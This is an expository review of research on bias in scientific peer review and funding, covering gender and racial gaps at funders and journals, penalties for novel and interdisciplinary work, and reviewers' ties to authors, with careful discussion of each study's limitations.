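In 1995, the Swedish Medical Research Council awarded postdoctoral fellowships to 16 of the 62 men who applied and 4 of the 52 women. After a court ruled that the reviewers' scores were public documents, Wennerås and Wold tested in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997) whether men won more often because they had published more. Each reviewer had scored applicants from 0 to 4 on competence, relevance and methods, and the council multiplied the three scores. Women averaged 5 to 10% lower on each scale, and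 multiplying the scores widened the gap to 19%.

Wennerås and Wold measured productivity in impact points. Each paper earned points equal to its journal's impact factor, the average number of citations a paper there gets in a year. In their main model, each point added 0.0033 to an applicant's competence score, while being a man added 0.21 and knowing a committee member added about as much. A woman therefore needed 64 more points than a man to get the same score (0.21 divided by 0.0033), or about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 points, so a woman needed about 2.5 times the average output to score the same as an average man.

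That ratio is much less certain than the gap in scores. Reviewers presumably judged applicants' output by more than impact factors, so impact points only roughly measure what they saw. A rough measure makes the estimated value of each point too small, and so the number of points needed to offset 0.21 too large. If a point were worth twice the estimate, a woman would have needed 1.8 times the average output.

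In *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, Ulf Sandström, who studies research evaluation, later reanalyzed the council's records. He reports that the original calculations can be reproduced, but that the gender effect largely disappears in models that allow for differences between committees and fields. Preclinical researchers published often in international journals, whereas researchers in social medicine often used national journals and report series, which earned few impact points. Wennerås and Wold had included field and committee in their models, which can adjust for a strict committee but not for an impact point being worth more in one field than in another.

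Sandström (2024), in *Reproducibility*, goes further in the notes to the dataset and says that after normalization the disadvantage falls on men. A result that changes direction with the method of adjustment is weak evidence of bias against either women or men. The 11 committees judged 114 applicants, about ten each, which is too few to estimate each committee's standard very precisely. The records still show a large disparity in awards, but they no longer provide a reliable estimate of bias.

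### Judging the scientist or the science

In 2014, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research unintentionally created a better comparison when it began replacing its existing grant programs with two new ones. It told reviewers in one program to focus on the proposed research, and in the other to put explicit weight on the caliber of the applicant. Holly Witteman and colleagues (2019) analyzed 23,918 applications from 2011 to 2016, 15.8% of which succeeded. After adjusting for age and field, they found that men's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's in both the old programs and the new program focused on the research, differences that could easily be due to chance. In the program focused on the applicant, the gap was 4.0 points and statistically significant.

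Women's research proposals therefore seem to have been about as competitive as men's, but women did worse when reviewers judged the applicant. Reviewers may have underrated women whose records were as good as men's. Women may also have had less extensive records because of career breaks or less support earlier on, and a program that rewards records would then put them at a disadvantage even if its reviewers were impartial. Applicants were also not randomly assigned to the programs, so the men and women who applied to each may have differed in ways that age and field do not capture.

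Across funders, the average gender gap is small. A 2023 meta-analysis covering more than a million applications estimated that men's success rate was 1 percentage point higher than women's (95% confidence interval from 3 points in men's favor to 1 point in women's). For resubmitted proposals, men's advantage was 9 points, but only seven studies had data on these. *Gender bias in grant allocation* (van den Besselaar et al., 2024) compared nine funding instruments in six European countries and concluded that gender bias has declined substantially since the classic studies and may now be almost absent. Individual programs can still have a gap even when the average is near zero, as the Canadian results show.

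Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, argue that larger and stronger studies have overturned many claims of pervasive bias against women in science. The evidence on the average funding decision supports their argument, but the evidence from journals is more mixed.

### Two studies of journals that disagree

In January 2021, Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues published an analysis of almost 350,000 papers at 145 journals. They found no general penalty for women. Reviewers gave papers with more women authors slightly higher scores in biomedicine and the social sciences, and slightly lower scores in the life and physical sciences. The predicted difference in scores was under 4% even between papers written only by men and papers written only by women. Among papers with similar review scores, editors were slightly more likely to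 accept women's papers in every area except the social sciences, where there was no clear difference.

A month earlier, Hagan, Topçuoğlu and colleagues (2020) had reported the opposite for the journals of the American Society for Microbiology in *Women Are Underrepresented and Receive Differential Outcomes at ASM Journals*. Among 79,189 papers, those with a woman as corresponding author were rejected 6.7 percentage points more often than those with a man. Ada Hagan then argued in *Peer Review Study Compromises Response to Gender Bias* that the larger study failed to account for several factors.

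In *Are Journal Editors Biased?* (2021), the physicist Athene Donald points out that Squazzoni and colleagues left out desk rejections, for which they lacked consistent data. Most papers at selective journals fail at this stage, and the Royal Society of Chemistry had found in 2019 that its editors were more likely to reject women's papers without review. Squazzoni and colleagues did check the number of revisions, which Donald says they ignored, and found no difference between men and women in the number of rounds before acceptance. At most of the microbiology journals, accepted papers by women took a few days longer from submission to publication, and *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (2026) reports a delay in a wider set of fields.

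Desk rejection cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Hagan and colleagues also found a gap after review, when editors rejected women's papers 5.6 percentage points more often than men's and invited revisions 5.6 points less often. Fox and Paine (2019), in *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals*, found a similar pattern among more than 23,000 papers in ecology and evolution. Editors were equally likely to send papers by male and female first authors to reviewers, but the women's papers then got slightly worse scores and were rejected more often.

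Both of these studies cover the life sciences, where Squazzoni and colleagues also found slightly harsher reviews for women, so field may explain part of the disagreement. Another likely reason is the choice of which authors to count. Squazzoni and colleagues mainly used the share of women among all of a paper's authors. At the microbiology journals, the gender of middle authors made almost no difference (0.2 points), but the gender of the corresponding author, usually the head of the laboratory, made a large difference. Averaging over all authors would hide much of a penalty that applies only to senior women.

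The microbiology records do not establish that bias causes such a penalty. When Hagan and colleagues considered only authors in the United States, the gap in desk rejections fell from 3.8 points to 1.4, so country explains more than half of it. The gap in rejections after review fell only from 5.6 points to 4.4. The researchers did not adjust for seniority, and they could not infer the gender of about 35% of corresponding authors from their names.

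*Science* also had a small gap, accepting 6.4% of papers with men as corresponding authors and 5.3% of those with women. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 13% of the difference to the topics men and women write about. After adjustment for topic, prestige, region and team size, women still had slightly lower chances of reaching peer review and of being accepted afterward. If women's papers had fared like otherwise similar papers by men, *Science* would have published about 18 more of them a year, an increase of around 12%.

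First authors had no consistent gender gap at *Science*. They are often students or junior researchers, and reviewers prejudiced against women in general should have marked down the women among them too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap for corresponding authors may partly reflect seniority, because men are more likely to be senior. Their data did not include seniority, but this explanation would also fit the microbiology results. Reviewers might instead judge women more harshly only when women lead the research, which would produce the same pattern in both sets of records.

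### Papers that women never submit

Journal records cover only submitted papers, so they miss differences in who submits. Ni, Basson and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,700 active researchers, 30% of them women, for *Gender differences in submission behavior exacerbate publication disparities in elite journals*. Among men, 48.7% had submitted a paper to *Science*, *Nature* or *PNAS*, compared with 37.0% of women, and the difference persisted after adjustment for academic rank. Men and women who had submitted reported similar rates of acceptance and desk rejection. If these men and women had each sent the same number of papers and had them accepted at the same rate, women would still have had 24% fewer papers per researcher in these journals, because a smaller share of women submitted.

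Men more often said that a specialized journal suited their work better, while women more often said that their work was not novel enough or that someone had advised them not to submit. These answers depend on what people remember and are willing to say, and the advice not to submit may sometimes have been sound.

Selective submission also makes equal acceptance rates harder to interpret. Suppose men and women write equally good papers, but women submit only their best 10% and men their best 20%. Impartial reviewers should then accept a larger share of the women's submissions, so equal rates would mean women faced a higher bar. For this reason, economists also compare how often accepted papers by men and women are later cited. Ni and colleagues found no significant gender difference in where researchers had sent their most cited paper. Few had sent that paper to an elite journal, so this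 is only weak evidence against the idea that women hold back strong work.

### Black applicants to US funders

Racial gaps in American research funding are larger than the average gender gap. Donna Ginther and colleagues (2011) analyzed 83,188 applications from 2000 to 2006 for the R01, NIH's main grant for individual research projects. Black applicants were 13 percentage points less likely than white applicants to be funded. Adjusting for education, training, earlier grants, publications and employer reduced the gap to 10 points. Applications with equally strong review scores were equally likely to be funded regardless of the applicant's race, so the gap arose before the final funding decision.

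Travis Hoppe and colleagues (2019) studied where the funding gap between Black and white applicants arose, using applications from 2011 to 2015. In that period, 10.7% of Black applicants' proposals won funding, compared with 17.7% of white applicants'. Three of the six stages they examined contributed to the gap: the choice of topic, the panel's decision whether to discuss the proposal, and the score it received. Black scientists more often proposed research on communities and populations, which had lower award rates than research on biological mechanisms. After they adjusted for other factors, including applicants' past achievements, topic accounted for more than 20% of the gap.

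Michael Lauer and colleagues at NIH reanalyzed the data in 2021 and found that proposals on the topics Black applicants favored did about as well in peer review as others. These proposals were funded less often mainly because they went to NIH institutes that could fund a smaller share of their applications. Topic therefore affects funding mostly through how Congress and NIH divide the budget.

Elena Erosheva and colleagues (2020) examined the scores that assigned reviewers submit before the panel meets. At the time, reviewers rated each application on five criteria (significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment) and then gave an overall score, with no fixed formula for combining the ratings. The study found little sign that reviewers used this freedom to weigh weaknesses more heavily for Black applicants. Differences in the five ratings fully accounted for the racial gap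 in preliminary overall scores. This doesn't rule out reviewer bias, since the ratings may themselves be biased.

Christine Yifeng Chen and colleagues (2022) also found racial gaps in funding at the National Science Foundation. From 1999 to 2019, white researchers' funding rate averaged about 8% above the agency's overall rate in relative terms, while Black researchers' was about 8% below it and Asian researchers' about 21% below. External reviewers' scores also differed by race. The team used the agency's published totals, so it could not adjust, as Ginther and colleagues did, for career stage, institution or publications. The figures therefore reveal little about the cause of the gaps.

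### Changing the name and removing the identity

Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) tested whether an applicant's apparent race or gender changes reviewers' scores. They took 48 real R01 proposals and replaced each lead scientist's name to suggest a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. 412 scientists each wrote initial reviews of three proposals. Scores hardly differed by apparent race or gender, and the result held under many statistical models. The team concluded that any bias in initial reviews must be negligible.

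Richard Nakamura and colleagues at NIH (2021) tested whether hiding applicants' identities changed the scores of real R01 applications. They used 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from matched white scientists, and 400 from randomly chosen white scientists. Reviewers scored each application both in its standard form and with identifying information redacted. In standard form, applications from the matched white scientists scored 0.20 standard deviations better than those from Black scientists. Redaction halved the gap to 0.10, because white scientists' scores got worse while Black scientists' scores did not change.

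The result looks more like the halo effect that Huber and colleagues suspected in their experiment with a Nobel laureate's paper. White scientists may more often have the kind of reputation that helps. If reviewers had been marking Black applicants down for their race, hiding it should have raised those applicants' scores.

Redaction may also have damaged some applications more than others. The applicants had not written their proposals for anonymous review, so redaction could do more harm to those who built their case around their own earlier results. White applicants may have written this way more often. To separate the two explanations, a funder would need proposals written for anonymous review. Some reviewers also recognized applicants despite the redaction, so the experiment may understate how much identity matters.

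### How a large gap can coexist with a null experiment

Forscher and colleagues kept each proposal's text the same whatever name it carried, so a proposal given a Black name still had the topic and research record of the scientist who actually wrote it. If a Black scientist had fewer well-funded mentors in graduate school, then fewer early grants, and so has less preliminary data, reviewers who treat every name alike will still give that scientist's proposal a lower score. The experiment removes this difference by design, so its null result is compatible with a large gap in the records. The result is also compatible with topic effects, since changing a name does not move a proposal to an institute with less money.

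The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest bias. With about 1,200 reviews, the margin of error is 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations by a rough calculation, about as large as the change that Nakamura and colleagues found. An effect of that size matters when most applicants fail. If scores follow a bell curve and the best 17.7% of white applicants' proposals win funding, a group whose scores are 0.10 standard deviations worse will have a success rate of about 15.2%. That 2.5-point difference would be roughly a third of the seven-point gap that Hoppe and colleagues observed.

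Finally, reviewers who suspect a test of racial bias may take care not to show any. This explanation is the weakest, though it cannot be ruled out. The reviewers recruited by Nakamura and colleagues were not deciding real awards either, yet they scored Black scientists' standard applications lower, so an artificial setting alone does not remove the gap.

The data best fit an account in which reviewers react little to a Black name itself, reputation gives a modest advantage that white applicants have more often, and a larger difference already exists when the proposal arrives. Half of the gap in matched applications remained after redaction, and the gap was present in the preliminary ratings, before any panel discussion. The size of each part is uncertain. The difference that exists before review may itself reflect bias by earlier reviewers and employers, who decided who got the grants and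 jobs that make a record look strong.

### What NIH has changed

For applications due on or after January 25, 2025, NIH reviewers no longer score the investigator and the environment. They score the research's importance, rigor and feasibility, and only judge whether the applicant's expertise and resources are sufficient. NIH made the change partly to reduce the influence of reputation. The halo effect suggests that the change could narrow the racial gap somewhat, and the Canadian evidence suggests that it might do the same for the gender gap. But reviewers still see applicants' names, and a reputation can raise the feasibility score as easily as it raised the investigator score.

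NIH has also made changes outside peer review. In 2025, it canceled hundreds of grants that it associated with diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of them funded research on health disparities, which Black scientists propose to study more often than white scientists do. That November, NIH announced that its institutes would stop using paylines, the score cutoffs that had largely determined which proposals won funding.

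Ginther and colleagues found that equal scores led to equal chances of funding, but their data come from years when institutes used paylines, and the finding may not hold without them. If NIH adopts its August 2026 proposal to release broad categories instead of final scores, outside researchers will be unable to test this by comparing applicants with the same score unless the agency gives them the underlying numbers.

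## Novel and interdisciplinary work in scoring experiments and decision records

In the NIH records, an application's chances depended partly on its topic. Scientists often make the related complaint that reviewers prefer safe projects in an established field to projects that are unusual or combine fields. Such a preference is a bias only if reviewers hold unusual work to a stricter standard, since unusual work may be more likely to fail.

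### How researchers measure novelty

Most measures treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones. Suppose a librarian labels a research proposal with four keywords: diabetes, sleep, gut bacteria and smartphones. These form six pairs. If earlier papers have combined every pair except gut bacteria and smartphones, one pair in six is new, and the proposal's novelty score is 17%.

Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced another common measure in 2013, based on the journals in a paper's reference list. For each pair of journals, they counted how many times papers published that year cited both, then shuffled the references to see how often this would happen by chance. If papers cited two journals together 60 times, and the shuffled references average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the pair scores −4, which is unusual. A paper's novelty depends on its most unusual pairs (the 10th percentile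 of its scores), and its conventionality depends on its median pair. A paper can rank high on both if it adds a few unusual sources to an otherwise ordinary list.

These measures detect whether a paper draws on unusual material, not whether its claims are surprising. The two versions of Mahoney's paper on rewarding children had the same introduction and methods, so they would presumably have scored about the same, although one of them contradicted what the reviewers believed. An author can also raise a paper's score by citing a journal from a distant field in passing. Scientists also disagree about what "novelty" means. *How should novelty be valued in science?* points out that they use the word for anything from showing a familiar phenomenon in a new system to testing a hypothesis with no precedent.

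### Research proposals at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied novelty in a real competition for seed money at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. The team randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 researchers at the school, who scored the proposals' likely impact from 1 to 10 without seeing the applicants' names. Only some of the reviewers worked on these diseases.

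After adjustment for other features, the most novel proposal had a predicted score 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), a difference of about one standard deviation of all the scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty was associated with higher scores.

Applicants chose how novel to be, so the random assignment does not make this a randomized test of novelty. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and proposal features such as length, but they had all this information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. Since novelty differs only between proposals, the estimate depends on far fewer cases than the number of scores suggests. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that the most novel proposals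 may really have been less promising on average.

Their other finding is more secure. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, the researchers could compare specialists and nonspecialists on the same proposal. They measured intellectual proximity by how closely the keywords of a reviewer's own papers matched those of the proposal. The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones.

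Specialists may be harsher because they notice more flaws. They were not especially hard on proposals that were both close to their work and highly novel, as would be expected if they wanted to hold back competitors, and their scores did not drop suddenly for the very closest proposals. Whatever the reason, this harshness is unfair mainly when some proposals get closer reviewers than others. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores would have moved them by an average of 32 places out of 150, though some of that is presumably noise. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places.

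### Applicants to the European Research Council

Larger funding records also suggest a penalty. The European Union set up the European Research Council in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analyzed 8,717 applications from the council's first seven years. They could not read the proposals, so they judged novelty from the applicants' publications in the previous five years. An applicant counted as highly novel if at least one paper was in the top 1% of its field for citing pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together.

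Highly novel applicants were less likely to win a grant, and the penalty was larger for early-career researchers. The penalty also appeared among applicants with highly cited papers. This is evidence about the applicants rather than the projects they proposed, since someone with one very unusual paper may propose an ordinary project.

The council's panels may not have objected to novelty itself. In the first round, each panel judged 100 to 200 applications on only a short proposal and a CV, and passed about a fifth. Veugelers and colleagues suspect that panels saved time by looking at citation counts and the prestige of applicants' journals. Nesvisky writes in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that citation counts over two or three years undervalue novel papers, whose influence comes largely from other fields. A panel that relied on such counts would mark down novel researchers without judging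 how novel they were.

Caution among applicants does not explain the result, since about 1% of their papers were in the most novel 1%, the same share as for scientists worldwide. People with novel records were more likely to apply to a French program for new research areas and a Swiss one for breakthrough research. The French program did not favor them, and the Swiss one funded them less often.

Reviewers may be more tolerant of novelty when a scientist has a strong reputation. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) describes a comparison of Japanese grants in which competitive funding was associated with more novel work than internal university funding, but only for high-status scientists. For low-status scientists, competitive funding was associated with less novel work. A penalty for novelty may therefore fall mostly on low-status scientists.

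Rejection may also discourage researchers from taking risks. Early-career applicants who failed in the European Research Council's second round went on to do less novel work. Veugelers and colleagues tentatively suggest that these applicants had learned that risk-taking is not rewarded.

### Papers at *Cell* and the physics journals

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found a different pattern at journals in *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submissions to 47 physics journals. They used Uzzi's measure of novelty and adjusted for conventionality and other features. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6). The average acceptance rate was 32%.

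Conventionality helped even more. The most conventional fifth of papers had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* was an exception. In general, the papers with the best chances added a few unusual combinations to a familiar base.

The preference for novelty came mostly from editors. *Cell*'s editors sent the most novel fifth of papers to reviewers 14.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Across the journals with data on reviews, reviewers' recommendations had little relation to novelty, though at the physics journals the most novel papers were 5.8 percentage points more likely to get a favorable recommendation. After review, *Cell*'s editors accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 percentage points more often among papers with equally enthusiastic reviews.

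The editors may have seen merits in the novel papers that the reviewers' recommendations did not capture. But *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2021), an earlier draft of the study, also looked at manuscripts submitted to both biology journals and found that their editors responded differently to novelty in the same manuscripts. This suggests that editors' tastes, or their journals' aims, at least partly explain the decisions.

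The main weakness is missing papers. To measure a rejected paper's novelty, Teplitskiy and colleagues had to find the version that another journal later published. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing from the analysis, and the physics data include only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 novel and 1,000 ordinary papers and accepts 200 of each. If researchers can find 60% of the rejected ordinary papers but only 40% of the rejected novel ones, they will calculate acceptance rates of 29% for ordinary papers and 38% for novel ones. This false advantage of nine percentage points is larger than the advantage found in the pooled data.

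Nobody knows whether rejected novel papers are harder to find. Teplitskiy and colleagues checked their results on *Cell* submissions for which they had the original manuscript, and found that revisions did not create the pattern. The check does not answer the question about rejected papers, because they had a published version of those submissions too.

### Why proposals and papers may fare differently

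The findings conflict less when only reviewers are compared. Reviewers at the medical school marked down very novel proposals, while those at the journals were neutral or slightly favorable toward novelty. The strong preference for novelty at *Cell* came from its editors. The medical school had no equivalent role because the average score decided which proposals won.

The remaining difference could arise because journal reviewers judge finished work. Gross and Bergstrom (2021) argue in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* that even unbiased reviewers will be harder on unusual ideas before the results are known. Suppose reviewers think a safe project has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 1 point, and an unusual project has a 10% chance of producing one worth 5. They expect 0.8 points from the first and 0.5 from the second, so they fund the safe project. If both projects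 go ahead anyway and succeed, journal reviewers will prefer the paper worth 5. They apply the same standard as the funding reviewers, but they can see the results.

In this example, the reviewers may also be right about the odds. But if the unusual project really has a 30% chance of success, its expected value is 1.5 points and they have made a serious mistake. Records of funded projects cannot easily show which is true, because rejected projects are often never carried out.

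Journals also receive a filtered sample of novel work. A scientist may have nothing to submit if an unusual experiment fails, but may submit it to *Cell* if it succeeds. Novel submissions would then be better than average, and impartial editors would accept more of them. Reviewers at *Cell* did not rate the novel papers more highly, which counts against this explanation only if reviewers can recognize good novel work.

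A difference in field is a less likely explanation, because *Cell* and the medical school both deal with biomedical research. The choice of novelty measure may matter more. Boudreau and colleagues counted keyword pairs that had never appeared before, and found a penalty only for extremely novel proposals. Uzzi's measure is based on journal pairs that are rare but not necessarily new, so the most novel fifth of journal submissions may have been less radical than the most novel fifth of proposals.

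Another theory is that reviewers disagree more about novel work, which is then rejected wherever acceptance requires consensus. Neither study found more disagreement about novel work. A study could test the difference between proposals and papers directly by asking reviewers to judge the same ideas in both forms.

### What published papers add

Novel papers that get published may wait longer for acceptance. Liang, Mao and Li's *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process?* examined more than 700,000 biomedical papers and measured novelty by how far each paper disrupted existing knowledge, according to later citations. As this measure rose from −0.1 to 0.1, the predicted time from submission to acceptance rose from 100 to 137 days. Reviewers may have doubted the more novel papers more, or those papers may have needed more checking. The data contain no rejected papers, so they can't show whether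 novelty affects the chance of acceptance.

How authors describe their work may also influence reviewers. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared authors' claims of novelty with reviewers' comments for 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications*. Authors claimed new results in 87% of the introductions, new theory in 38% and new methods in 30%. Reviewers also commented most often on the novelty of the results, but they considered a wider range of contributions.

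Among papers that scored high on Uzzi's measure, reviewers commented more favorably on novelty when the promotional language was stronger. Stronger promotion was associated with more disagreement among reviewers only for moderately novel papers, where there may be more to argue about. But authors may promote a paper more when it has more to offer, so the language may not have caused the praise. Because the study included only papers the journal had accepted, it cannot show whether bold claims help a paper get accepted.

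A third kind of evidence comes from how often rejected papers were later cited. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 submissions to three leading medical journals, which accepted 62 of them. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that other journals published 757 of the rejected papers. The accepted papers were cited more on average, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without outside review.

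Missing all 14 papers is weaker evidence against the journals than it seems, because a random choice of 62 from the 819 published papers would miss them all about a third of the time. The journals selected better than chance on average, so the result is still poor, especially as publication in a leading journal tends to attract citations. But the study did not measure novelty, and some of the 14 may have suited a specialist journal better.

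Such misses are also unusual. According to *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, papers that one journal had rejected received on average only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

### How a panel can mark down mixed proposals

Interviews and case studies had long suggested that peer review disadvantages interdisciplinary work, but *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) found that quantitative studies had not yet firmly confirmed it. In 2016, Lindell Bromham and colleagues published stronger evidence from more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Program. Applicants had listed their projects' fields, and the team treated two fields as distant if proposals rarely combined them. According to a summary by Veugelers and colleagues, more interdisciplinary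 proposals were less likely to be funded.

A panel can pass over interdisciplinary work even if no reviewer dislikes mixing fields. Suppose a panel of ecologists and economists funds each group's top-ranked proposal, and each group ranks proposals by their value to its own field. The best ecology proposal would contribute 8 points to ecology, and the best economics proposal 8 points to economics. A third proposal combines the two fields and would contribute 6 points to each. Each group ranks it below the best proposal in its own field, so the panel funds the other two, although the third has the highest total, at 12 points.

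An interdisciplinary proposal may also have to satisfy more people. If ecologists and economists each independently approve 60% of the proposals they judge, a proposal that needs approval from both groups has a 36% chance, compared with 60% for one that needs approval from only one. If specialists are harsher on work near their own field, as they were at the medical school, both groups may also give the proposal lower scores.

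The Australian result does not show which of these happened, or whether the mixed proposals were weaker. A team that divides its effort between two fields may do less well in both. But Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, cite a study by Seeber and colleagues in which the penalty was smaller when reviewers did not sit on single-discipline panels. This suggests that part of the penalty comes from how funders organize their reviewers.

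### Interdisciplinary topics and interdisciplinary references

Xiang and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had conflicting results because they measured different things. They analyzed 128,950 papers submitted to 62 Institute of Physics journals from 2018 to 2022, and separately measured how interdisciplinary each paper's topic and references were. A program assigned fields to each paper, based on its title and abstract, and to each work it cited.

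Their index is 1 − Σ s<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of a paper's references in field i and s<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of fields i and j on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the average difference in field between two of the paper's references picked at random. If half of the references are in physics and half in biology, and the similarity of these fields is 0.2, the index is 0.4. If the second field is closer to physics, with a similarity of 0.6, the index is 0.2.

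The two kinds of mixing had opposite associations with success:

| One standard deviation more mixing in | Chance of a favorable review | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |
| References | +0.7 points | +0.9 points |

An interdisciplinary topic was not a disadvantage when the references were equally broad. This may be because a question that spans two fields requires knowledge of both, or because editors choose reviewers from both fields, who expect to see their own literature. Journals that covered several subjects favored papers with interdisciplinary topics or references, while single-subject journals accepted fewer of either. This fits the idea that specialists undervalue contributions outside their field, although authors may also send their best interdisciplinary work to journals that welcome it.

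These differences are small, and they are still subject to selection bias. The publisher had received 224,259 papers, but Xiang and colleagues could measure only those they found in a public database. If journals often reject papers that mix topics, and those papers never reach the database, the true penalty is larger than the measured one.

The advantage for broad references also doesn't independently support the finding that journals favor novelty, because papers with broad references and papers that score as novel may largely be the same papers. Both studies include the same publisher's submissions from 2018, and Xiang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.89 between Uzzi's novelty measure and a standard measure of how interdisciplinary a paper's references are.

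A lower chance of funding for each proposal does not necessarily mean less funding over a career. Ye Sun, Giacomo Livan and colleagues (2021) used records of 44,419 grants from British research councils to compare researchers whose grants spanned several disciplines with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers' publications had less impact at first, but they eventually won more grants and more money, possibly because they had more programs to apply to. However, the records cover only successful applications, so the comparison leaves out people who tried to build an interdisciplinary career and never won a grant.

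## Reviewers with ties to the authors or a stake against them

The experts who understand a specialized paper best have often worked with its authors or hope to publish a similar result first. A personal tie, such as a shared employer or a past collaboration, may make a reviewer generous. A reviewer whose research is close to the authors' may be better informed, but also more sympathetic to their approach. A rival has something to gain from a rejection. One reviewer may have all three relations to an author, so their effects are hard to separate.

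### Colleagues and coauthors

In *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008), Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten followed up Wennerås and Wold's study of Swedish fellowships by examining a later round of applications for medical research funding. They reported that applicants with a tie to a panel member still had an advantage, scoring about 15% higher after adjusting for publications and for differences between committees. Excluding the members with ties may not remove this advantage, because in the earlier study they had already been barred from scoring those applicants, and the extra points came from the rest of the committee.

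The Swedish Research Council replied in Läkartidningen, a Swedish medical journal, that ties to panel members could be correlated with high scores without nepotism. For example, panel members may come from strong departments, whose other applicants are also strong. The council also rejected Hällsten and Sandström's proposal that non-researchers lead the process, because it wanted established scientists to judge applications.

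Comparing reviewers of the same paper deals with much of this problem. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, using 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*. They measured how many steps of coauthorship separated each reviewer from the nearest author. A coauthor is one step away, and a coauthor's coauthor is two. On a four-point scale, reviewers one step away scored a manuscript 0.23 points higher than those at least three steps away, and reviewers two steps away scored it about 0.09 points higher. The predicted chance of recommending rejection was 7% for coauthors and 20% for the most distant group.

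*PLOS ONE* tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, and it doesn't limit how many papers it accepts, so reviewers have less room to favor friends on grounds of taste and less reason to limit how many papers they support. A reviewer who has only a coauthor in common with an author also has little to gain from nepotism. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore think much of the preference comes from schools of thought, since scientists who are close in the coauthorship network tend to agree on which methods and assumptions are sound. If so, excluding coauthors would remove only part of the bias, and editors would also need to choose reviewers from different parts of a field.

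This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The first step of distance lowered scores by 0.14 points and the second by 0.09. These estimates were not statistically different, but they are too imprecise to show that the two steps have equal effects, so coauthors may well give an extra bonus out of loyalty. Authors had also suggested more than half of the coauthors who reviewed their papers. They presumably chose the friendliest ones, which would make coauthors in general look more generous than they are.

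### An economics journal

Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2023), in *Clubs and Networks in Economic Reviewing*, analyzed nearly 8,000 submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, which shows reviewers the authors' names. Its editors desk-reject about two-thirds of papers. The researchers compared authors whose papers went to the same editor, adjusting for their publications, employers and other features of their careers. Authors who had attended the same PhD program as the editor were 5.2 percentage points more likely to avoid desk rejection, though this estimate was only marginally significant. Sharing a program of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of economists, with the editor was associated with a 12.2-point advantage. The editor's own coauthors had a 26.5-point advantage over distant authors.

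Career records don't fully capture the quality of a particular paper, so some of these advantages may reflect better papers. The estimates for reviewers are more reliable because they come from comparing different reviewers of the same paper, adjusting for how lenient each reviewer usually is. Reviewers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to give a positive recommendation to an author from their own PhD program, and 3.7 points more likely if the two had worked at the same place. Both results were again only marginally significant. For authors with at least two ties to the reviewer, the advantage was 6.7 points and the statistical evidence was stronger. Editors did not discount recommendations from reviewers with ties.

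Carrell and colleagues also counted later citations to the accepted papers. If editors accepted weaker papers from people they knew, those papers should have fewer citations than other papers by authors with similar records. Papers by an editor's coauthors had about 172 fewer citations, and papers by coauthors of the editor's coauthors had about 87 fewer. Papers whose authors had several ties to a reviewer had about 48 more, though this estimate was marginal.

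This could mean that editors use their connections to favor friends, while reviewers use theirs to recognize good work. But the largest estimate rests on only seven or eight papers. The journal accepts 6.2% of submissions, or roughly 500 papers over the period, and only 1.5% of its published papers had an author who had written with the editor. One highly cited paper among those seven or eight could have changed the average substantially.

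### When a former colleague becomes an editor

Another approach is to compare what the same authors publish in a journal before and after someone they know becomes an editor there. Neveu and Neveu (2025), in *Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing*, did this for the two years before and the two years after each appointment at *Nature* and 32 related journals, which employ full-time professional editors. Only 56 editors had a former coauthor who published in their journal during either period.

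After the appointment, the odds of publishing in the journal were 2.2 times as high for the editor's former coauthors as for other authors with the same number of earlier papers there (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.24). By comparison, each additional paper an author had published in the journal in the two years before the appointment multiplied the odds by 2.6.

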